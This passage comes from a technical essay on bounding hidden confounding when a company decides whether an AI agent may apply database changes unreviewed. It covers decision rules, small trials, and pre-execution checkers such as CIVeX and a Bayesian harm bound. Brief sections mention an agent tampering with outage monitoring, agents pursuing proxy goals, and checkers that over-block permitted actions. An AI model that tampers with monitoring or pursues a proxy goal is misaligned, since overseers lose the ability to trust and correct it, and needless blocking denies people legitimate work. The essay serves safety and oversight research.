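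Better records are often a more reliable remedy. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that a lasting factor such as a patient's frailty does not harm their method if the records contain good substitutes for it, such as age, other illnesses and recent test results. They doubt that medical records contain such substitutes for social and economic status. When the test for memory fails and the missing factor has no good substitutes in the records, they advise against using their bounds and recommend collecting more information or using methods designed for partly hidden states.

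### Agents that take many steps

None of these studies tested agents that use software tools, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A whole task can be much riskier than the limit on each action suggests. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of an outage in a ten-change migration, each change can have only about a 0.5% chance of causing one. The logged rate of 2% is four times too high, even before allowing for confounding.

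The log may also contain almost no examples of what the agent would do. If engineers had an independent 40% chance of applying each change immediately, they would apply all ten immediately in about one migration in 9,500. An agent that skipped review at only one or two steps and otherwise followed the engineers' practice would act much more like the engineers in the log, so its bound would depend less on assumptions.

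The assumption that hidden factors are fresh at each step is probably wrong for most such logs. An engineer who distrusts a migration tends to hold one change after another, and an agent that misread its instructions at the start will carry the mistake through the task. The company could record part of this lasting factor by asking the engineer, before the first change, to rate how risky the whole migration looks.

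## Choosing to act, refuse or experiment when risk is an interval

Choosing a Λ gives the company a range for the agent's outage risk, but the company still has to decide whether to let the agent act. The range is 1.4% to 3.2% at a Λ of 2, and 1.1% to 5.6% at a Λ of 4. If the agent doesn't act, the engineers make the changes, and their outage rate in the log is 3.2%. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) explains that no decision rule is best for such a range in an absolute sense. A rule can be best only by a particular criterion, and different criteria favor different rules.

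### Rules for deciding on a range

The simplest rule is to act only if the worst-case risk is below the limit. An automated gate on an agent's tool calls could apply this rule. The agent's worst-case risk is below the 5% limit at a Λ of 2 and above it at 4, so the company would approve the agent at 2 and refuse it at 4. The rule doesn't account for how well the engineers do.

The company could instead pick the option with the lowest worst-case risk. Economists call this *maximin* because they usually measure welfare and maximise its minimum. Under this rule, the agent ties with the engineers at a Λ of 2 and loses at any higher value. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological decisions. For example, *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel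 Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a large class of problems, a decision-maker can satisfy maximin by ignoring all the data.

Manski has applied a different criterion, minimising the largest *regret*, the gap between the result of the chosen option and that of the best one. At a Λ of 4, the agent could cause from 210 fewer to 240 more outages than the engineers per 10,000 changes. The largest regret is therefore 240 outages for choosing the agent and 210 for keeping the engineers, so the criterion narrowly favours the engineers. At a Λ of 2, it favours the agent, which cannot do worse than the engineers and might cause 180 fewer outages.

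The answer changes if the company can divide the changes at random between the agent and the engineers. Suppose the agent handles a share δ. At a Λ of 4, the company could lose up to 210(1 − δ) outages by giving the agent too few changes, or up to 240δ by giving it too many. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) shows that the largest regret is smallest when these two losses are equal:

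$$210\,(1-\delta) = 240\,\delta, \qquad \delta \approx 0.47.$$

The largest regret is then 112 outages instead of 210, and the combined outage rate is at most 4.3%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general reasoning. A planner who splits the cases is sure to treat some wrongly, but the largest possible total mistake is smaller. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often forbid splitting when the cases are people, but this objection doesn't apply to database changes. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, all of which sometimes choose at random.

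The most conservative rule is to change current practice only where improvement is guaranteed. At a Λ of 2, the agent is guaranteed to be no worse than the engineers, but it is not guaranteed to be better.

| Rule | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 | Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if the worst case is below 5% | Agent | Agent | Engineers |
| Minimise the worst case | Tie | Engineers | Engineers |
| Minimise the largest regret, all or nothing | Agent | Agent | Engineers |
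| Minimise the largest regret, splitting allowed | Agent | 62.5% to the agent | 47% to the agent |
| Depart only for a guaranteed improvement | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |

The rules differ most at a Λ of 3, where the agent's risk could be as high as 4.4%, which is within the company's limit but higher than the engineers' risk. The regret rule has no fixed limit and would select the agent for any Λ up to about 3.7, although the risk could exceed 5% once Λ passes 3.5. A company with a firm limit should therefore apply the regret rule only to options that meet the limit. The table also treats the logged rates as exact, but allowing for sampling error would break the tie at a Λ of 2 in the engineers' favour.

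### When the baseline is uncertain too

We know the engineers' outage rate from the log, but the risk of other baselines can be as uncertain as the agent's. Suppose the experienced engineers are leaving, and the company must either apply every change immediately or review every change. With Λ = 4, the usual formula gives a risk of 1.1% to 5.6% for applying everything and 2.8% to 8.8% for reviewing everything.

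Applying everything has a lower worst-case outage rate than reviewing everything. But if reviewing everything is the baseline, applying everything is a guaranteed improvement only if its worst-case rate, 5.6%, is below the baseline's best-case rate, 2.8%, which it is not. In the triage world these are the true rates, so a company that switched from reviewing everything to applying everything to minimise the worst case would double its outages.

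Jin and colleagues define both rules and note that they can differ whenever Λ is above 1. Hess and colleagues call the rules equivalent, which is correct for a baseline whose result can be determined from the log, but not for the baseline here.

Minimising the worst case also gives odd results when Λ is very large. With no limit on hidden confounding, the worst cases are 60.8% for applying everything and 42.4% for reviewing everything. Reviewing now has the lower worst case, mainly because engineers did it more often, so fewer of its results are unknown.

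### Learning where to depart from the baseline

Most logs record differences between cases, so the company can choose which cases to hand over rather than handing over all or none. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018; journal version 2021) gives a method for this. The analyst names a baseline policy and a family of candidate policies. For each candidate, the method finds the record weights within the limits set by Λ that make the candidate look worst against the baseline. It sorts the records by how much they count against the candidate, then gives the highest allowed weights to those above some threshold and the lowest to the rest. It then adjusts the candidate to improve this worst case and repeats the process.

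The baseline's gain over itself is zero, so the method never has to recommend a policy whose worst case is below the baseline's. As Λ grows, fewer other policies are guaranteed to improve on the baseline, until the method recommends only the baseline.

Kallus and Zhou tested this on data from the Women's Health Initiative. They learned policies for hormone therapy from 48,458 women in the non-randomised part and evaluated the policies on 13,594 women in the randomised part. The baseline was to treat nobody, and the outcome was blood pressure, with an invented bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits.

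When the bonus was small, treatment was bad for almost everyone. Methods that ignored confounding did harm, while the robust method avoided the harm but had no room to improve on the baseline. With a medium bonus, the methods that ignored confounding still did harm, but the robust method beat the baseline at moderate values of Λ, mostly by treating younger women. With a large bonus, treatment was good for almost everyone, and the robust method treated too few women and did worse than a method that ignored confounding.

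An analyst cannot know beforehand which of these situations she is in. Kallus and Zhou suggest learning a policy for each of several values of Λ, then plotting how badly each policy could do if the true value were different. In the hormone data, a policy learned at Λ = 1.05 could do much worse than the baseline if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy learned at Λ = 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker.

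One drawback for the database is that the method's baseline must be a rule that uses only recorded information, such as "review everything". The engineers' practice does not qualify if they use private knowledge. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a policy's worst case with the average outcome in the log, which here is the engineers' 3.2%.

The method is also more cautious than its own assumptions require. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound, because Kallus and Zhou, like Zhao and colleagues, allow weights that add up to the wrong number of cases. At Λ = 2, the sharp bound shows that applying everything is no worse than reviewing everything, whereas the looser bound allows it to be 2.1 percentage points worse. Hess and colleagues put more blame on the single threshold, because a small error in the estimated propensities can move it, which changes the weights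 of many records at once.

### What caution costs and gains

Hess and colleagues minimise the sharp worst case directly. They compared their method with Kallus and Zhou's and with two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding. The simulated data had one recorded factor, one hidden yes-or-no factor and two possible actions. Both robust methods received the true strength of confounding, written Λ here and Γ by Hess and colleagues. Each score is the change in the outcome relative to choosing actions at random, averaged over ten runs, and lower scores are better.

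| True Λ | Standard (weighting) | Standard (doubly robust) | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.71 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| 8 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

At a Λ of 2, the sharp method achieved about 15% less gain than the standard weighting method. At a Λ of 6, the standard method lost almost all its gain, while the sharp method kept most of its own. An analyst who thinks confounding is weak therefore gives up some gain by using the sharp method, but in these simulations she would have lost far more by using the standard method if confounding was actually strong.

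In practice the true Λ is unknown. Hess and colleagues set it to 7 in a simulation and ran their method with assumed values from 1 to 100. Their method clearly beat the standard doubly robust method even at 100. Kallus and Zhou's method improved as the assumed value approached 7, then quickly fell back to the baseline. The results differ because the two methods use different decision rules. A method that minimises the worst case must still choose something when the assumed Λ is huge. It chose well in this simulation, but the same behaviour would be dangerous when choosing between applying everything and reviewing everything.

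To test their method on real patients, they used the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then hiding blood pressure from the methods. With an assumed Λ of 24, their method produced the best policy for prolonging survival, although deletions of this kind shift the odds of treatment by a factor of only about 2. They could identify 24 as the best value only by using the trial results, which an analyst with only the confounded records would not have.

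More data does not always reduce the value lost by choosing cautiously. In *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection*, Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues (2026) simulated a problem with a hidden state and six candidate policies. One selector chose the policy with the best estimated value, and the other chose the policy with the best pessimistic score. With 2,000 logged episodes, both fell about 0.09 short of the best candidate. With 128,000 episodes, the first selector made no mistakes and the pessimistic one fell 0.18 short, possibly because its penalty for what could not be learned from the log did not shrink.

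Adding a seventh candidate that imitated the logged behaviour cut the pessimistic selector's shortfall to 0.04, but this worked because the logged behaviour was good. When the researchers swapped the rewards of the two actions, adding the imitation made the pessimistic choice worse in four of five simulated environments. Falling back on present practice is only as safe as that practice. The selector was a heuristic used outside the conditions in which the theory guarantees its results, so these numbers illustrate the risk but do not measure how common it is.

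### Conditions of the "no harm" guarantee

Hess and colleagues say that if the estimated worst-case comparison with a baseline is negative, the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline and do no harm. They prove a weaker result, which requires a bounded outcome and a Λ at least as large as the true one, and which adds an allowance for sampling error to the estimate. One part of the allowance depends on how flexible the family of policies is, and another depends only on the outcome's range, the number of records and Λ.

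For a yes-or-no outcome, 10,000 records, a Λ of 2 and 95% confidence, the second part of the allowance alone is about 0.95. The estimated worst case would have to show outage risk falling by more than 95 percentage points, which is impossible from a rate of 3.2%. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take about 90 million records. The estimator also assumes a continuous outcome, such as downtime, rather than a yes-or-no outcome, such as an outage.

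Kallus and Zhou prove a similar guarantee, with an allowance of at least 41 percentage points for the same log. These allowances are large because they cover every policy the search might pick and use inequalities that hold for any data. For one policy fixed in advance, such as applying every change at once, an ordinary confidence interval is far narrower. A company that lets an algorithm search for a policy can get a similar benefit by setting aside part of the log and testing only the chosen policy on it, but neither approach helps if Λ is too small.

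### What a small trial buys

The dispute over Λ concerns only the unknown rate at which held changes would fail if applied without review. Claim A holds if that rate is below 7%. The company can measure the rate by applying, without review, a random sample of the changes that engineers have chosen to hold.

If the true rate were 7%, the chance of all 42 such changes going well would be $0.93^{42}$, or 4.7%. If all 42 go well, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%, whatever the engineers' reasons for holding changes, but we could not say this from another 4,000 records of the engineers' own choices.

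A good agent can easily fail such a strict test, so the company might prefer a longer trial that tolerates one outage.

| True failure rate of held changes | Chance of no outage in 42 | Chance of at most one outage in 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (rota world) | 43% | 62% |
| 4% | 18% | 25% |
| 8% (triage world) | 3% | 3% |

The company has to choose the trial design before starting. If it planned for 42 changes, saw one outage and then extended the trial to 66, an agent with an outage rate exactly at the 7% limit would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%. A failed trial does not prove the agent is unsafe, since one outage in 42 changes is a rate of only 2.4%.

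Claim B requires an outage rate of at most 4%, and showing this takes 74 changes without an outage. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of getting through 74 changes without an outage is only 22%. If the claim is about future changes, the 2% rate among applied changes is also uncertain. Allowing for both uncertainties raises the number of outage-free changes needed for claim A from 42 to 54.

The draw has to cover every held change. If engineers can exempt the ones that worry them most, a clean run gives no evidence about the exempted changes. In that case, the company could narrow its proposal to match the trial, so that the agent applies changes at once unless an engineer objects. This still uses the engineers' private knowledge, but an engineer must look at every change.

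### Whether such a trial is acceptable

The trial deliberately skips a precaution that someone thought necessary. In the triage world, the company should expect 3.4 outages among the 42 changes, compared with 1.7 after review. Launching the agent without a trial would cause 240 extra outages per 10,000 changes in that world. The trial is easiest to defend when the company is unsure which practice is safer, when it can quickly undo a failed change, and when the customers an outage would affect have accepted that kind of risk.

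An engineer who is certain that a change will destroy data should not apply it just because a random draw selected it. She should be able to stop it, and the company should count that change as a failure or as outside the agent's remit. Running the trial only in quiet hours with extra staff on call would reduce the harm, but the trial would then measure a safer practice than the one the company intends to adopt.

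Kallus and Zhou recount that doctors increasingly prescribed hormone therapy to prevent disease because non-randomised studies suggested that it protected the heart. In the randomised part of the Women's Health Initiative, researchers had to stop the treatment early because the women who received it had dangerously higher rates of heart disease. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. The trial exposed its participants to harm, but far more women had already been taking the same risk without anyone learning from it.

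### The harm done by refusing

Refusing the agent can also cause harm. In the rota world, keeping the engineers means 120 avoidable outages and 6,000 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 changes. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) makes the same point in general, using a hypothetical cancer drug. Patients live one year on average with the existing treatment, and either four months or five years with the new one. A conventional trial has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a worse drug and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a better one. The expected loss is about 12 days of life if the new drug is worse and almost ten months if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would cut the larger loss to about ten weeks and raise the smaller one to about seven weeks.

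The stakes for the database are not lopsided in this way if only outages count. At a Λ of 4, acting could cause up to 240 more outages than refusing, and refusing could cause up to 210 more than acting. But reviews also take time. If an outage takes up as much time as 50 reviews, skipping 6,000 reviews saves as much time as avoiding 120 outages. Counting that saving, the possible loss from acting falls to the equivalent of 120 outages, and that from refusing rises to 330. The regret rule would then give the agent 73% of the changes, or all of them if the company could not split them. The 5% limit would still rule out giving it all of them.

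One argument for refusing is that it leaves the decision with people who may have information missing from the log. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) uses this idea in a method that learns which cases an algorithm should decide and which it should pass to a person. If the assumed limit on confounding is correct, the combination is guaranteed to improve on both the people alone and an algorithm that uses only the recorded information. Jin and colleagues likewise suggest leaving people free to choose when the bounds are too wide to support a compulsory rule.

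Another reply is moral. The regret rule gives equal weight to an outage the company causes by launching the agent and one it fails to prevent by keeping the engineers. Someone who thinks the company is more responsible for the outages it causes will want stronger evidence for launching the agent than for keeping the engineers. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski (2008) finds that when the best policy is unclear, minimising the largest regret always means splitting the cases, unless there are large fixed costs or moral duties of this kind.

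Neither reply justifies refusing forever. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns that institutions that always favour the status quo may never learn whether an innovation is better. He proposes splitting cases between the two and revising the split as results come in. If the company gave the agent a random 47% of the next 1,000 changes, it would expect about 9 outages among them in the rota world and about 26 in the triage world, a difference large enough to resolve most of the disagreement about Λ.

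## Checking an AI agent's action before it runs

So far, the company has been deciding about one kind of change and has had time to study the log. An AI agent with access to a database may propose hundreds of different actions a day, so a program has to check each one before it runs. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks whether there is good evidence that the action would cause the improvement the agent predicts. Common safeguards check instead whether the agent's command is well formed, whether policy permits it and where its inputs came from.

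### From a tool call to a verdict

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are commands to other software. CIVeX turns each call into a causal question about what the average outcome would be if the agent set a given variable to a given value. In Pearl's notation, this average is $E[Y \mid do(T=t)]$.

CIVeX uses a *causal graph* that people drew beforehand to check whether the action's effect can be estimated from the log. Arrows in the graph show which variables influence which, and a two-headed arrow between the action and the outcome represents a hidden confounder. Without a two-headed arrow there, CIVeX can estimate the effect by comparing cases with the same values of the recorded common causes (*backdoor adjustment*). It also supports *frontdoor adjustment*, which can sometimes estimate the effect despite a hidden confounder by using a recorded step between the action and the outcome.

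| Verdict | When CIVeX returns it |
|---|---|
| Execute | The log can answer the question, the lower confidence limit on the benefit reaches a set threshold, and the cost is acceptable |
| Reject | The log can answer the question, but the lower limit is below the threshold or the cost is too high |
| Experiment | The log cannot answer the question, and the action is cheap and reversible |
| Abstain | The log cannot answer the question, and the action is costly or irreversible |

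CIVeX lets calls that only read or compute something run without this analysis, and rejects malformed or forbidden ones.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes to add an index to a database table to make searches faster. The outcome is the delay saved, in milliseconds. According to the graph, the table's query volume and write volume influence both whether it gets an index and how much time the index saves, and there is no hidden confounder. A regression that adjusts for the two volumes estimates a saving of 3.10 ms, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 2.85 ms. The lower limit is above the threshold of 0, and the cost of 0.05 is below the maximum of 0.5, so the verdict is "execute". CIVeX then issues a certificate with the graph, the assumptions, the method, the estimate, the lower limit and a digital fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can replay the decision.

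If the graph had a two-headed arrow between the index and the saving, CIVeX would not use the regression. It would request an experiment, then repeat the analysis on the randomised results.

Rovai proves that if the graph is correct and the confidence limit is valid, CIVeX has at most a 5% chance of executing any given proposal whose average effect is harmful. The 5% bound applies to each proposal separately, so an agent that made 1,000 harmful proposals could have about 50 of them executed. The certificate covers only the average effect, so a company worried about rare outages would have to use outages as the outcome it measures.

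### Results on simulated workflows

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of work, including database indexing, service restarts and data migrations. Within each kind, the action helped in roughly half of the cases and did harm in the rest, so its name alone did not show whether it would help. In 1,050 cases, any hidden confounder was moderate. In the other 840, the "adversarial" cases, Rovai made the confounder strong enough that harmful actions looked good in the log and good ones looked harmful.

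Executing a helpful action or refusing a harmful one adds the size of the action's effect to the score. Executing a harmful action subtracts the size of its effect, and refusing a helpful one subtracts 30% of it. Refusing every action therefore gives a positive score.

| Method | Harmful executions, moderate | Score, moderate | Harmful executions, adversarial | Score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
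| Knowing the true effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Approving what looks good in the log | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, step by step | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, step by step | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |

CIVeX executed no harmful actions in the 1,890 cases. It correctly executed an action in 39.4% of the adversarial cases. Acting would have helped in 54.5% of them, so it missed more than a quarter of the helpful actions.

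With experiments switched off, CIVeX did no better in the adversarial cases than refusing everything, because the graph correctly showed a hidden confounder and CIVeX therefore could not use the log. The simulator supplied the experiments as ideal randomised trials, without the delays and outages that experiments on a live system can cause. In the moderate cases, certificates based on the log alone raised the score by 0.61 over refusing everything, and experiments added another 0.25.

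The two Anthropic language models received the same graph and a summary of the same data. Rovai gave them two worked examples and told them to reason step by step, to execute only if the lower limit was not negative, and to abstain when in doubt. Opus nearly matched CIVeX in the moderate cases, but in the adversarial ones it often abstained where CIVeX ran an experiment and then acted. The step-by-step adversarial results cover only five of the seven batches of cases because the budget ran out. When Opus had to answer in one word with no examples, it executed harmful actions in 5.7% of moderate cases and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Rovai limits the conclusion to these two models and these prompts, and other models might well do better.

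Zero harmful executions in 1,890 cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases came from only seven random seeds. Rovai recommends the much more cautious calculation that treats each seed as a single observation, under which up to 42.9% of new seeds could contain a harmful execution. If all the cases were independent, the true rate per case would be below about 0.16% with 95% confidence.

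A further test used real characteristics of infants from a US trial and simulated outcomes. Its graph listed 25 recorded confounders and no hidden ones. CIVeX executed 10 harmful actions in 7,470 decisions, compared with 487 for a rule that always acted. Rovai notes that none of these tests reproduces a particular production system, and that CIVeX has no defence against tampering with the graph.

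### Replacing a yes-or-no entry with a degree

All of these results depend on the graph. Rovai tested one kind of error by relabelling recorded confounders as hidden ones. CIVeX still executed no harmful actions, though its correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. But the altered graphs still showed that confounding was present, so the test did not cover graphs that omit it.

Leaving out a hidden confounder that exists is a more dangerous mistake. If the company's graph had no two-headed arrow between skipping review and outages, CIVeX would certify from the log that skipping review lowers the outage rate by at least about 1.4 percentage points. In the triage world, skipping every review would instead raise it by 2.8 points. A follow-up paper, *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026), found that certificates fail when the graph wrongly omits confounding, and that randomised checks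 exposed the error.

The company could always include the arrow, but CIVeX would then hardly ever use the log. Supplying several candidate graphs doesn't help either. CIVeX takes the lowest limit across them, but if any graph makes the question unanswerable, it treats the question as unanswerable for the whole set. The company therefore has to assume either no hidden confounding or an unlimited amount.

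A breakdown value makes the choices in between available. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe a version that anyone can read off a confidence interval. In the index example, the lower limit is 2.85 ms. To bring it down to zero, hidden factors would have to make the indexed tables at least 2.85 ms better than the others even without an index. If the company allows for a bias of up to $B$, CIVeX could execute when

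$$\text{lower limit} - B \ \ge\ \text{threshold}.$$

| Bias allowed for | Lower limit after allowing for it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None (no two-headed arrow) | 2.85 ms | Execute |
| Up to 1 ms | 1.85 ms | Execute |
| Up to 4 ms | −1.15 ms | Experiment |
| Any amount (two-headed arrow) | None | Experiment |

Rovai's certificate format can include such a sensitivity bound, but the tested version uses only backdoor and frontdoor adjustment. The limit could also be expressed on the Λ scale. For the company's claim that the action risk is below 5%, the certificate would record a breakdown value of about 2.9, which allows for sampling error. The program would execute only if the company had chosen a Λ below that value beforehand.

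A large breakdown value is not enough by itself. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study in which 100 patients with terminal cancer who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than 1,000 similar patients who did not. The study had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier. Randomised trials later found no effect, even though the lower limit on the difference in the 1976 study was about 100 days, which seems a lot for hidden factors to explain.

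By contrast, Zhang and Small find a lower limit of only 6 percentage points fairly convincing in a study of depression among people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash. The study covered only crashes in which the driver was not at fault, and such crashes happen nearly at random.

They also suggest a simple form of benchmarking, which compares a hidden factor with a measured one by their effects on the outcome. In one study, women who had lost a sibling in childhood or adolescence had 0.52 fewer years of education on average. The sibling's disability might explain part of the gap, but the records did not show which siblings had been disabled. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability mattered no more than that, it could not explain the whole 0.52, even if every sibling who died had been disabled and no other sibling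 was. Sampling error leaves some doubt, because the confidence intervals for the two effects overlap slightly.

### The worst case among plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that considers many hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the observed data and a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The check starts with a *prior*, a set of weights for how believable each hypothesis is before any data, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. It then finds the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that remain plausible, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

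To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the program ranks them by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior weight of the true hypothesis}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step, and the true harm probability never exceeds the bound. The reason is that data generated by the true hypothesis rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

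Suppose the company considers only the rota world, with a prior weight of 80%, and the triage world, with 20%. Both give the log the same probability, so

$$\frac{P(\text{triage} \mid \text{log})}{P(\text{rota} \mid \text{log})} = \frac{P(\text{log} \mid \text{triage})}{P(\text{log} \mid \text{rota})} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1 \times \frac{1}{4}.$$

The weights stay at 80% and 20% however long the log gets. Getting 95% confidence if the triage world is true requires an α below 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. At α = 0.009, both worlds stay in the set, the bound is 5.6%, and the program blocks the agent's action. Averaging over the two worlds would give a risk of 2.7% and allow the action. An α of 0.3 would also allow the action, because it removes the triage world from the set.

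Randomised evidence can change the weights. If 42 held changes were chosen at random and applied without review, and none caused an outage, the triage world's weight would fall from 20% to 1.7%, still above the 0.9% cutoff. After 53 such changes, that world would fall below the cutoff and drop out, and the bound would fall to 2%.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent records. The bound is the harm probability under the hypothesis for which weight times harm probability is highest. Once there is enough data, it is at least the true harm probability, provided that every pair of hypotheses predicts different data. The rota and triage worlds predict the same data, so the method would pick the rota world however many records were collected (80% of 2% is more than 20% of 5.6%). Its bound would therefore be 2% even if the true risk was 5.6%.

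Faulty monitoring can cause the same kind of tie. The hypotheses "the log records every outage" and "the log records every outage that monitoring detects" fit the data equally well until monitoring first misses one. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both hypotheses very probably stay in the set until then. The program could therefore avoid a first act of tampering with the monitoring, provided tampering counts as harm under the true hypothesis.

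The guarantee holds only if the prior gives the true hypothesis some weight, and the list of hypotheses may be infinite but must be countable. If every hypothesis on the list assumes no hidden confounding and there is some, the guarantee doesn't apply. A very broad prior, on the other hand, can make the bound too loose. Suppose the company lists 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, with failure rates for held changes without review ranging from 0% to 100%. They all fit the log, α has to be below 0.00005, and every hypothesis stays in the set. The bound is then Manski's 60.8%. To get it under 5%, the company would have to exclude every failure rate of 7% or more, which amounts to assuming a Λ below 3.5. The prior therefore limits how much hidden confounding is assumed, as Λ does, and the log is no more help in choosing it.

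Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game where a program repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards. Any reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With a small α, the check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses.

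They list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the weights for realistic hypotheses. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one remedy. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty makes acting look risky.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it is predicted to add too much risk of harm compared with staying silent. They measure safety by what the data and prior imply, not by the true state of the world, and leave open whether these are good enough for recognising the relevant hazards.

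### Predicting what an agent will choose

The methods above are for judging an action the agent has already proposed. Before deployment, a company might also want to know which actions an agent would choose in a new setting. Past behaviour is the obvious evidence, but observers see it only in the settings they set up, as when Jiang and Colditz recorded how 200 AI agents handled the same tasks.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an agent's observed behaviour can show about its choices in other settings. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action that model rates best. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the setting where people observed it. Even then, several models can fit everything the agent has done but lead to different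 choices in other settings.

In one invented example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and the records list each patient's blood pressure as one of two levels. The new patients all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of past patients had naturally. One model that fits the records gives treatment 1 an 80% success rate in the new setting and treatment 0 a 20% rate. Another model fits the records equally well but gives treatment 1 a 40% rate and treatment 0 an 80% rate, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

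The limits come from the same reasoning as Manski's bounds. The records include outcomes at the new blood pressure only for the 40% of patients who had it anyway. Among them, everyone given treatment 1 recovered, as did half of those given treatment 0. If everyone had that blood pressure, the success rate would therefore be between 40% and 100% with treatment 1 and between 20% and 80% with treatment 0. In the AI's model, treatment 1's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than treatment 0's to 80 points higher.

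If 90% of past patients already had that blood pressure, only 10% of the outcomes would be unknown, and a large enough difference between the treatments would show which one the AI would reject. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if observers can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. They prove that when the new setting fixes known variables at known values, their condition for ruling out an action is exact, meaning that whenever the condition fails, some model that fits the behaviour would make the agent choose that action.

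If the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Some knowledge of the new setting narrows the range but may not settle the choice. In a variant of the example, the AI moves to older patients, and 90% of them have the blood pressure that 40% of the earlier patients had. Its model could rate treatment 1 up to 55 points worse for patients with that blood pressure, and observers still can't rule out either treatment.

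The range widens if the agent's model of the setting in which people observed it is slightly wrong, or if the agent pursues a goal that only resembles the intended one. In the original example, treatment 1 could be up to 55 points worse, instead of 40, if the model's probabilities may be off by a total variation of 0.1. It could be up to 64 points worse if the agent uses its own measure of health, which agrees with the intended one in at least 90% of the cases the intended one counts as healthy.

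The same approach can bound how much harm the agent's model predicts from an action, but it tells us almost nothing about fairness. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the model would predict a different outcome for the same person in a different social group. The agent's behaviour can't rule out that there is no difference, or show that the difference is small.

Observing the agent in several settings tightens the bounds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt on the extreme case. If an agent keeps choosing optimally through a wide enough range of changes, its choices reveal the relevant parts of its causal model exactly. Few deployed agents will have such a record, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also concludes that observing an agent's policy is not enough to identify its model. A company that cannot predict an agent's choices can still check each action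 when the agent proposes it. However, records from the old setting are good evidence only if the action has the same effects in the new one.

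## Reporting a safety margin and checking someone else's

The person who approves the agent will probably read a summary of the analysis and little else. If the summary gives only a breakdown value of 3.5, she cannot tell whether 3.5 is a lot, who chose the 5% limit, or whether the team tried other claims first. A full report on the database agent fits in one paragraph:

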